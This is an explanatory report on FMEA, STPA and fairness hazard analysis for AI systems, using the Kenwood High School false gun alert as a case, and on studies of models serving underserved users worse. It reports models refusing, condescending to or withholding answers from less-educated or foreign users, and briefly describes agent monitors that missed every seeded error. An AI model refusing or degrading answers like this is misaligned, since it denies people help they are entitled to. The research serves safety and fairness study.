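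Detection scores for AI deserve particular suspicion because they often assume that a person will notice the mistake. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes a sample FMEA of an AI system in a hospital's workflow. It gives a model that is not robust an RPN of 240 (3 × 8 × 10), with the highest possible detection score. When a faulty output from that model leads a doctor to misinterpret the patient's data, severity rises to 10, but the detection score is only 2, so the RPN falls to 120. A score of 2 is justified only if someone would catch nearly all of these misinterpretations. Physicians using Chanda and colleagues' skin-disease assistant reached the right answer only about a third of the time when the assistant was wrong.

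Language models can now draft an FMEA. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that they write faster than a committee and sometimes suggest failures it had not considered, but their scores are inconsistent and experts have to check them. It is therefore reasonable to use a model to suggest extra failures, but not to rely on its scores. A clinic could ask a model for fifty ways patients might misunderstand the chatbot, then keep the ones its staff and patients recognise.

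### Using FMEA to audit AI

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) built FMEA into a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine ethical risks in large commercial AI systems. The auditors first ask what the product is for and whom it could affect. They then map the people and components involved, start the FMEA, collect documents about the data and the model, and test the failures that the FMEA ranked highest. They add the test results to the FMEA, and the company decides whether to launch, change or abandon the product. In this audit, a failure includes any breach of the company's declared principles, such as fairness or privacy, even if the software works as its engineers intended.

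Raji and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on two hypothetical products. One was a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. When the auditors listed the failure modes of this seemingly harmless product, they found that the failures mostly affected people who show emotion differently, including autistic people and people from cultures where they are expected to keep a straight face in formal photographs. The suggested remedies were more varied training data and an opt-in smile trigger. The other product was a screening tool for child abuse. A false positive could separate a family and a false negative could leave a child in danger, so the company might have to cancel the project.

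These examples explain the procedure well, but they don't test it, because auditors can't discover anything unexpected in an invented product. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company that employs them. But those auditors can inspect training data and unfinished models, which companies often keep from outsiders as trade secrets.

Liu and colleagues adapted the procedure for medicine and divided the work between the developer, who can retrain the model, and the hospital, which usually can't. A hospital that finds a failure can still add human checks, restrict the system's use or withdraw it. The FMEA helps decide which groups of patients and types of case to test separately. Liu and colleagues treat results for small groups as leads to follow up in a larger sample. They also warn that the RPN "is not a measure of safety" and that nobody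 should use it to set a threshold for acceptable risk. In their view, its only uses are to rank the risks of one system and to provide a baseline for the next audit.

Oakden-Rayner, Palmer and colleagues (2022) tried this version in an audit of a real model that detects hip fractures in emergency patients. They scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 but left out detection, because hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures and nearly every row would have had the same detection score. Multiplying nearly every row by the same number would have made little difference to the ranking. But a reader who saw only the final scores would not learn that most of the failures were hard for staff to notice, which is alarming.

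The audit uncovered several conditions in which the model failed repeatedly. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a Lancet Digital Health editorial that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy republished, reports that the audit also found a drop in the model's sensitivity, the share of fractures it caught, at the threshold chosen in advance. The errors that Liu and colleagues show from this work include a missed fracture so obvious that a radiologist would hardly overlook it. The audit shows that the method can find real faults, but because it took place before clinical use, it does not show that patients came to less harm as a result. No second team audited the same model to see whether it would find the same faults, which would be the most useful further test after the antibiotic study.

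Two papers from 2026 extend FMEA to AI agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. It lists 12 failure modes, each with its causes, the signs that reveal it and the controls that limit it. For example, when an agent relies on stale memories, the sign is an unsupported claim that keeps recurring, and the controls include letting old memories expire.

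The table has no scores, so it avoids the problems of the RPN, but each deployer has to decide which failures to prioritise. It is most useful as a checklist. Pan and colleagues' case studies, including one on how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode, illustrate statistical methods and do not test the table. One of their general points applies to any FMEA. A count of failures means little without a record of how much the system was used, because ten missed emergencies could be ten out of 100 or ten out of 10,000.

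In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) use the severity part of FMEA after an agent has started work to decide which monitoring findings people should look at. They ran an unfinished auditing agent 220 times on the accounts of 120 invented companies. In 100 of the runs, the documents contained one deliberate error. The monitoring software produced 10,453 findings and passed 243 to people, a 43-fold reduction.

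That figure overstates how well the method works. Of the 243 findings, 220 arose because the simulation mistakenly counted hidden Mac files as missing documents. The other 23 all came from one monitor, to which the researchers had assigned a higher severity in advance, so the triage did little more than sort alarms by source. The experiment also left out probability and the extent of the damage, which the full method includes.

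The monitors also could not distinguish the runs with deliberate errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the agent was treating every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 findings in every run and obscured everything else. The monitoring did identify this defect, and fixing it would be the right first step. But the system missed all 100 deliberate errors, so these results can't show that its triage sends the important failures to people.

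### One failure at a time

An FMEA normally assumes that when one part fails, everything else works. The clinic gave the filter's misses a detection score of 4 for fluent patients because the nurse reads the unflagged messages every evening. But if false alarms have kept her busy all day, she may skip that reading, and the score is wrong on those days. The table treats the staff row and the model row separately, even though they depend on each other.

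Suppose the filter misses 10 emergencies a month and the nurse normally catches nine in ten of the emergencies she reads. If her mistakes had nothing to do with the filter's, one emergency a month would get past both. But 8 of the 10 are written in limited English, which she also finds hard to understand. If she misses half of those 8 and catches the other two emergencies, four get past both. Pan and colleagues cite the same problem in teams of AI agents that run on the same model.

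A team could add rows for pairs of failures, but 50 failure modes make 1,225 pairs. Engineers often use a *fault tree* instead, which starts from one unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. At the clinic, an emergency goes unanswered overnight if both the filter and the evening reading miss it. Drawing the two misses together prompts someone to ask whether they have a common cause. But the tree still consists of failures, so it has no natural place for a case in which nothing has failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Each seems to have done its job, so an analyst checking them one by one could leave all three rows blank. STPA, the subject of the next section, starts from the hazard and looks at the instructions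 and feedback that pass between the parts.

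## How can a system fail when every part works?

Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. In her account, a *controller* (a person, an organisation or a piece of software) gives an instruction that changes some process, and feedback shows the controller what happened. The controller relies on a *process model*, its picture of the current state of the process, which goes out of date without feedback. The clinic in Ohio told its patient when to come but heard nothing about the date she put in her calendar, so it had no reason to suspect a problem until she failed to appear. Asking her to repeat the day of the week would have supplied the missing feedback.

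Leveson's method for finding such gaps is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the view behind it, which is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are working as designed.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, set out the four steps from Leveson and Thomas's handbook:

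1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a death or an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who instructs whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for *unsafe control actions*. An instruction can lead to a hazard because nobody gives it, because somebody does give it, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
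4. Write *loss scenarios*, which explain why someone might give an unsafe instruction, or why a safe one might have no effect.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old Black student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos with friends while waiting for a ride home from football practice. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, was searching the school's camera footage for guns, and it flagged him.

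The school system expected false alerts and had a procedure for them. Omnilert's monitoring staff check what the software flags and forward some of it as alerts. Trained staff in the school system's safety office then validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals receive alerts and cancellations too, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The same update gives the times:

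- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues the alert.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

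In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him. In November 2026 he and three friends, who are also Black, sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. They allege that police handcuffed and searched all four.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

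Some parts of this system made mistakes. The software mistook a harmless object for a gun, and Omnilert's monitoring staff passed the alert on. The safety office corrected both mistakes within two minutes, but the police still came seventeen minutes later. School officials said Omnilert was working as intended, and the officers responded to the report they received. A more accurate model would have prevented this incident, but the next false alert could have led to the same police response.

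### The four steps applied to Kenwood

**Losses and hazards.** The school system should prevent at least two losses: an attacker shoots a student, or a police response injures, kills or traumatises one. The first can happen when someone has a gun at school and the police don't know, and the second when armed police believe that an unarmed student has a gun. An analyst needs to list both hazards, because reducing one may increase the other.

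**Control structure.** The table follows the alert from the camera to the students.

| Controller | Instruction | Recipient | What the controller knows about the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's software | Flag an image | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Camera footage |
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Forward an alert | School staff and police | The flagged images |
| School safety office | Validate or cancel the alert | Police if valid, staff if cancelled | Images and video |
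| Principal | Report a threat | School resource officer | Text messages, including an easily missed cancellation |
| School resource officer | Ask for help | Local precinct | The principal's report |
| Precinct | Send officers | Officers | The resource officer's call |
| Officers | Detain and search | Students | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and what they see |

Under the official procedure, the principal gives no instructions about an alert. An analyst who copied that procedure would leave her row out, but a principal who thinks she sees a gun will probably call someone. The diagram has to include what people can do as well as what they are supposed to do.

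Feedback was also missing. The safety office knew at 7:06 that there was no threat, but each person in the last three rows relied on what the person above had passed on. Ten people in the police department had received the original notification, and a police representative had helped cancel it, but that knowledge didn't reach the officers who drew their guns.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now checks each instruction for all four ways it could be unsafe. These examples come from different rows, and the second describes what happened.

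| How the instruction is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The safety office does not call the police about a real gun |
| Somebody gives it | The principal reports an alert that the safety office has cancelled |
| It comes at the wrong time | The safety office cancels an alert after officers have set off |
| It lasts too long | Officers keep a student in handcuffs after a search has found no gun |

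**Loss scenarios.** The principal's process model was wrong. She thought the threat was still active, partly because of the layout of the message on her phone, so she gave an unsafe instruction. The safety office gave a safe instruction, but it had too little effect. Cancelling the alert changed its status and notified the recipients, but people could still pass on the original picture, and the precinct had no routine way to learn of the cancellation.

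The principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, according to *Omnilert*, a page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights organisation that represents the students. A screenshot is a particularly bad way to pass on an alert, because it doesn't update when the alert changes.

### What the school system could require

Each scenario leads to a safety requirement:

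- Anyone who opens a cancelled alert must see "CANCELLED" across the picture, however far they zoom in. A screenshot from before the cancellation would still look live, so the system also needs a later check.
- Before sending officers, the precinct must ask the safety office whether the alert is still active. That would have worked at Kenwood even with the old screenshot.
- The safety office must phone any principal who has not acknowledged a cancellation within two minutes. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the students' allegation that the principal had not acknowledged hers, and eleven minutes passed before she reported the alert.
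- The precinct must tell officers that a call began with an AI alert, and whether anyone at the school has actually seen a gun.

The Lawyers' Committee recommends measures including a dispatch system that logs cancellations automatically. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended that the school system hold training twice a year and review how many people receive alerts. Fifteen people received the alert in this case. If each independently had a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them missed it. With five recipients, the chance would be 23%.

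Baltimore County Public Schools accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Training is probably the weakest of these measures, because it depends on a principal remembering the procedure when she believes a student is armed. The investigators also could not confirm that the original in-person training took place, because they received no attendance logs. The app and a check by the precinct would help even if someone forgot the training.

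Any requirement has to be checked against the opposite hazard, a delayed response to a real gun. The Lawyers' Committee wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This would have protected Allen, but if the safety office cancelled an alert about a real gun by mistake, the principal might lose minutes finding someone to agree with her. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a real gun. A student injured by a gunman at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that its system failed to detect the handgun before the shooting, in which another student died. A better rule might depend on what the caller knows. Police should come at once if the principal has seen a gun, but if she has only seen an alert, her report should trigger a call to the safety office.

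### Can software that ignores race still be unfair?

The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts passed on to the schools required a call to the police. Of every 2,500 flags, about 100 reached the schools and fewer than one required a call. Some of the rest showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes.

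According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a firearm. Only a small share of alerts needed police, which suggests that the software's scores are poorly calibrated, but confirming this would require the scores of the other alerts.

People had complained to the inspector general that the software flagged disadvantaged students and students of colour more than others. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyses a moving object and doesn't take a person's race or gender into account. The investigators wrote that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagreed. He told The Baltimore Banner that he was sceptical of using the technology on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and he questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities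 if the students had been white.

The inspector general's reasoning rules out bias from software using race to decide whom to flag, but not unequal error rates. The health model that predicted patients' costs underestimated Black patients' needs without using race. A gun detector could make more mistakes about dark-skinned students if a dark hand is harder to distinguish from a dark object in poor light, or if the training images contained few dark hands.

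Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless objects when the outline is clear and 3 in 10,000 when it is not. If the outline is unclear in 20% of sightings of light-skinned students and 60% of sightings of dark-skinned students, the false alert rates are 1.4 and 2.2 per 10,000. Dark-skinned students would face 57% more false alerts, even though the software does not use race to decide what to flag.

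These numbers are invented, and nothing published about Kenwood shows that Omnilert has this problem. Davis told WMAR that a Black person walking a dog past the cameras would cause a false alert and a white woman would not. The school system could test for the problem by having people with different skin tones carry the same phones, umbrellas and crisp packets past the same cameras, in the same poses, at noon and at dusk. The test would need thousands of passes to measure a rate as low as the one in the example, but far fewer if the testers chose objects that the software often gets wrong.

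To settle Davis's separate doubt about the principal, the safety office would have to compare how staff respond to alerts that show Black students with how they respond to alerts that show white students, because no test of the software could settle it.

### Blame and the nearest human

Eight days after the incident, Baltimore County Public Schools and the police promised extra steps so that staff would "fully understand and follow established protocols". On the same day, Public Justice (2025), an advocacy group, named the principal and wrote that she had contacted the resource officer on her own after the safety office had ruled out the alert. Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed. A reader following the story that autumn could easily have concluded that one careless person was to blame.

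The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

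The principal fits the description. Others had chosen the software, the text messages and the recipients, and had decided to send her pictures of possible guns that she was not supposed to act on. If the gun had been real and she had stayed silent, she might have faced worse criticism. But the idea can also excuse too much. She did not follow the procedure, and she reported a threat without finding out whether it was still active. The Lawyers' Committee, which also blames the company, insists that no AI system relieves school and police officials of their duty to use their own judgement.

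To prevent the next incident, it matters more whether a different principal with the same phone could easily have made the same mistake. The inspector general's finding about the zoomed picture suggests that one could. If so, disciplining or retraining one person leaves the hazard in place at the county's other schools. The lawsuit spreads responsibility more widely, accusing school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). No court has yet decided whether that is true, and the safety office promptly cancelled the alert, which counts against taking the accusation literally.

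### Treating unfairness as a hazard

STPA can include unfair treatment among the losses, but it gives analysts little help in recognising it. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for this, adapted from *preliminary hazard analysis*, an older technique that engineers use early in a design, before they know the details.

People who know the organisation work with specialists in bias. Together they draw a diagram of the process, showing its people, software and decisions. They then examine each step for ways it could treat someone unfairly, and trace each hazard to the next decision it would affect, because that decision is the last chance to correct the hazard before it spreads. They rate the hazard's impact and likelihood, look up the risk in a table, and propose a change to the process.

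| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

"Systemic" means that the hazard is built into the rules and will recur until someone changes them. The impact level can also be "none", for differences in treatment that are deliberate and justified, such as requiring a driving licence for a delivery job. The analysts still record these so that somebody can challenge them later. At Kenwood, they would examine the principal's decision to report an alert as one of the steps, and they would list Davis's question about white students whether or not the software was fair.

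Broccia and colleagues first presented the method to 12 academics, using an invented recruitment process. They then tried it on real recruitment at a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a school of a Swiss university with about 150. They interviewed human resources staff, drew a diagram of the process and had the staff correct the description. Two analysts separately marked hazards on printed diagrams, then compared their results.

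They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the university. Only four of the 29 directly concerned AI. In one of these, applicants who prepare with the same language model the employer uses to write interview questions may have an advantage. Most of the others would exist in an office without computers. For example, managers favour applicants with familiar backgrounds, a tired committee judges the last candidate differently, or someone writes a job description with a particular person in mind. An audit of the AI tools alone would have missed all of these.

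Working independently, the two analysts had only 13 of the 29 hazards in common, and one of them had led the development of the method. At the manufacturer, one analyst working alone would have missed 6 of the 15 hazards, and the other would have missed 2. There are probably also hazards that neither found. The university's staff pointed out informal and exceptional cases that never entered the official process, and called these the "messy world around these processes". The principal's missing row in the Kenwood procedure is an example of the same problem.

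The staff also knew which hazards were realistic and which remedies were suitable. At the university, they rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for checking the whole process, because one of them already had that responsibility. The manufacturer's director called it "super realistic" that a CV's layout could influence reviewers, but she refused to make applicants use a standard template because she thought this would seem too controlling at the first contact.

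The trial shows that the method can produce a list of hazards that employers recognise, but it provides little evidence for the risk ratings. Broccia and colleagues gave no detailed guidance for calibrating impact and likelihood and did not test whether the ratings were reliable. They suggested a remedy for every hazard, so the ratings did not affect what they proposed. Only three people from the two organisations took part, all on the employer's side, and a rejected applicant might have named other hazards. Only a follow-up of actual hiring decisions could show whether the remedies made recruitment fairer.

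### Choosing between STPA and FMEA

An FMEA of the Kenwood system would probably have a row for "software flags a harmless object". The existing controls would be two human reviews, and the second worked, so the risk would look controlled. The team might add "principal misses the cancellation", but only if someone thought that a message sent for awareness could bring armed police to the school. STPA makes the team more likely to see this, because the analyst has to ask what each person could cause to happen.

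FMEA is better suited to the allegations in the Nashville lawsuit, which concern camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. Each could have its own row in the FMEA table, with a test and a repair. A school system could therefore use STPA to find dangerous connections and FMEA to check the equipment. If it had time for only one, the choice should depend on which hazard it understood less well.

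In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). The interviewees described how they worked, then heard about FMEA and STPA and gave their first reactions. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the industry's fast pace. In an earlier study of eight people, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic. They concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and found that teams had little incentive to use them.

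The interviewees were giving opinions on methods they had just learned about, and only 2 of the 30 were engineers. In a stronger test, separate teams would apply each method to the same AI product before launch, then compare their lists with the incidents that followed, as Shebl and colleagues did for FMEA in hospitals.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that applying STPA to a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The Kenwood table has eight instructions, if validating and cancelling count separately, which at the same rate makes up to 32 unsafe control actions and 128 scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes less time than older methods and finds more scenarios, while Tetteh and colleagues regard cost as the main obstacle to using it. Both could be right, since STPA could be quicker than older methods and still take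 more time than a school system is willing to give it. But Baltimore County's three-year contract with Omnilert is worth $2.6 million, and an analyst could have started with the few instructions that put armed police in front of students.

The steps are simple, but the quality of the diagram depends on how well the analyst knows the workplace. At Kenwood, the analyst would have needed to know how an alert looks on a phone and whom a resource officer calls in the evening. A safety engineer would have had to ask a principal and an officer, and preferably watch them handle a practice alert.

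STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. This avoids the invented precision of an RPN, but it leaves a school system with 128 scenarios and no order in which to tackle them. The school system can rank them by the severity of the loss and then use whatever counts it has. For example, the safety office could check how often recipients fail to acknowledge a cancellation. If it happens once a year, a phone call each time is enough, but if it happens every week, the display needs to change.

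### Can language models do the analysis?

Filling in dozens of similar entries is tedious, so several research groups have tried using language models to do it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues review the earlier attempts. In one, fewer than half of the model's outputs were correct, and in another about half were. A third group found the results unreliable without human intervention. With Raeisdanaei and colleagues' own tool, engineers still define the losses, hazards and control structure. GPT-4o then uses the control structure diagram to generate unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, which an engineer accepts or rejects.

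Tetteh and colleagues list typical errors of such tools, such as citing safety standards that don't exist or writing requirements too vague to test ("the system should be safe"). They address incomplete lists by having ordinary software create a slot for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe action. The language model must then fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply.

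They also ran STPA on the tool itself, to see whether the models would recover the rules the researchers had already written for it. A pair of stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of 21 rules for writing an analysis and all 8 rules for managing the tool. A weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. Better models therefore seem to help, but the researchers counted a rule as recovered when certain wording appeared in the output, so an analysis could mention every topic and still be wrong about the system.

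A model that works from documents can also miss people to whom the documents assign no task. Under Baltimore County's written procedure, the safety office validates or cancels each alert, and principals receive notifications for awareness. A model working from that procedure could have filled every slot for the safety office and the police correctly but had no slot for the principal, because the procedure gave her nothing to do.

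## Do AI systems work less well for underserved users?

The clinic's emergency filter, which misses more of the urgent messages written in a second language, is an invented example, but researchers have measured gaps between groups in real systems. These range from zero to more than 25 percentage points, depending on the model, the trait and the task.

### The same question with a different biography

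In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user in front of multiple-choice questions and compared the answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. These models were already old when the researchers presented the work at a conference in January 2026.

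The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. In one part of the study, pairs of biographies had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows how many science questions each model got right.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
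| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's score hardly changed with the user's biography. Claude lost about 4 points for the less educated American and less than 1 for the educated Iranian, but 26 for the less educated Iranian. A tester who varied education only among Americans, or country only among graduates, would have missed most of Claude's drop. Llama 3 lost 21 points even for the educated American, so it may have had trouble with any biography.

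With other biographies, GPT-4's science score fell to 93–94% for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. All three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions when given a non-native English speaker's biography than when given none. MIT News' *Study* reports significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions, but GPT-4's drop on science questions was not significant in the paper's main experiment.

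Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It declined to tell one villager when ovulation usually occurs and suggested a subject closer to his interests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

Some of these replies suggest another explanation, which is that the model may have taken the user's biography as a role to play. Claude answered a question about investing as if it were the user, writing, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A model playing an uneducated villager will get science questions wrong even if it has no bias about villagers' abilities. The user still gets a wrong answer, but the developer would need to fix the confusion about roles as well as any prejudice.

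### Stating an identity or sounding like it

Most people don't tell a chatbot who they are, but the way they write may reveal something about them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stated identity with dialect by asking Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to respond to 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean. Others gave no identity but put the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard English.

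Qwen never refused. Gemma evaded the task in 4% of about 2,200 requests in standard English without a biography, 5% of requests in African American English and under 1% of requests in Singapore English. The rate was 29% when the user said he was Black, and about 19% across the white and Singaporean biographies.

Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity sets off safety filters and that dialect gets past them. Their counts support only part of this. Adding any biography, including a white user's, led to far more evasions, and without a biography, African American English did no better than standard English. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals on policy grounds. Others were requests for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. But the sentences were the same for everyone, and Gemma was still 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail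 a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white.

The replies to dialect were also slightly more negative in tone, which the researchers treat as a loss of protection. For example, in replies about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., users who said they were Black or Singaporean mostly got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while requests in dialect got replies that mentioned his conviction and prison sentence. Someone who wanted the facts would prefer the replies to dialect. The researchers represented each dialect with a single fixed sentence, so the study provides little evidence about how well AI systems would answer dialect speakers' own questions.

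### Simpler explanations for poorer students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) to explain mathematics and science problems to 100 invented Indian students and 100 invented American students. They scored each explanation with readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a reader needs to understand a text.

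Income affected every model's explanations. GPT-4o-mini's were 0.61 grade levels simpler for low-income Americans than for high-income ones, and 0.43 simpler for low-income Indians. It also wrote explanations 0.76 grade levels simpler for disabled Americans, although GPT-OSS wrote more complex ones for disabled Indians. Students from less prestigious colleges got simpler explanations too, as did Indians who had gone to school in Hindi or a regional language. The widest gap between the most and least privileged profiles was 2.55 grade levels.

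Caste, race, gender, type of school and Indian school board made no significant difference in most comparisons. Race did make a difference in some. For example, GPT-4o wrote simpler mathematics explanations for one group of Hispanic students than for white students. An audit of only race and gender could therefore have found no problem with most of these models and missed the effect of income.

Gupta and colleagues object that the models simplified explanations without evidence of what any student could do, though they accept that a simpler explanation could help a student with limited English. The Indian Institutes of Technology offer a good test, because their students have all passed the same very competitive entrance exam. GPT-4o-mini still wrote explanations 0.68 grade levels simpler for disabled students there.

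The readability score can't show whether the students lost anything, because it depends on the length of words and sentences. In one example, Qwen explained a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor at grade level 18.7 for a wealthy student at an elite college and at 8.4 for a poor, disabled student from a rural area. Both explanations wrongly subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get the capacitor's voltage, which is really about 173 volts because the two voltages peak at different times. The harder explanation was no better as physics, but it reached the answer, while the simpler one used up its length limit on basic concepts.

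### Plain wording, health literacy and Chinese

Two studies of medical questions used newer models and found smaller gaps. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users while keeping every clinical fact. GPT-5.4-mini then answered 82.4% of the questions correctly when they were written in the style of someone with low literacy, and 83.4% when the original questions came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

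Jin and colleagues' comparison was fair because it kept every clinical fact, but real patients leave facts out, as participants in the Oxford trial did. The result therefore shows that plain wording alone did little to reduce this model's performance, but it doesn't show that people with low literacy get equally good advice.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what AI answers to health questions leave out. They turned 60 low-risk questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, varying whether the phrasing was formal or casual and whether the wording suggested high or low health literacy. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model scored how much important content each answer had lost, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and gave the same score as humans about four times in five.

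The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But low-literacy wording worsened the score for loss of content by an average of 0.117 points, equivalent to about one answer in nine dropping by a whole point. The score worsened in all five models. Casual phrasing made no difference to it. Chinese answers were better than English ones by 0.145 points overall, though Llama was an exception.

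An effect of 0.117 is small. In English, citing a medical authority in the question made answers worse by almost the same amount. The choice of model mattered far more, since Llama's average was 0.79 points worse than DeepSeek's. A clinic that wants to help patients with low health literacy would gain more by switching from Llama to DeepSeek than by eliminating Llama's literacy gap.

The Chinese result is good news for Chinese speakers, but models have an enormous amount of Chinese text to learn from. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research that found models have severe weaknesses in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. It also describes worse results for Indian languages when people type them in Latin letters, as many do on their phones, even when the model seems to understand what they want.

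### Where the gaps come from

Language models have trouble learning facts that appear rarely in their training data. A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts the next piece of text badly. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. If one phrase appears a thousand times as often as another, the rarer one gets about a thousandth of the correction, and later training can overwrite what the model learned from it. Models also split text into pieces before processing it, usually keeping common English words whole but breaking words from less common languages into fragments, which are harder to learn from.

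Developers can make the shortage worse when they clean the data. Deas and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that automatic filters for quality and offensive language remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.

After a model has learned from text, developers use preference training to teach it to give answers that people rate highly. Raters who know little about a subject may favour answers that confirm what they already believe. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American English. Training that penalises mistakes can also teach a model to hedge or refuse when a question is unusual.

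A model may serve some users worse because of what it guesses about them. Claude gave some users the right answer and withheld it from others, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. Kabbara, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT News that training may encourage a model to withhold information from people it might misinform. A model may also treat plain wording as a request for less content. More training data would not fix either problem.

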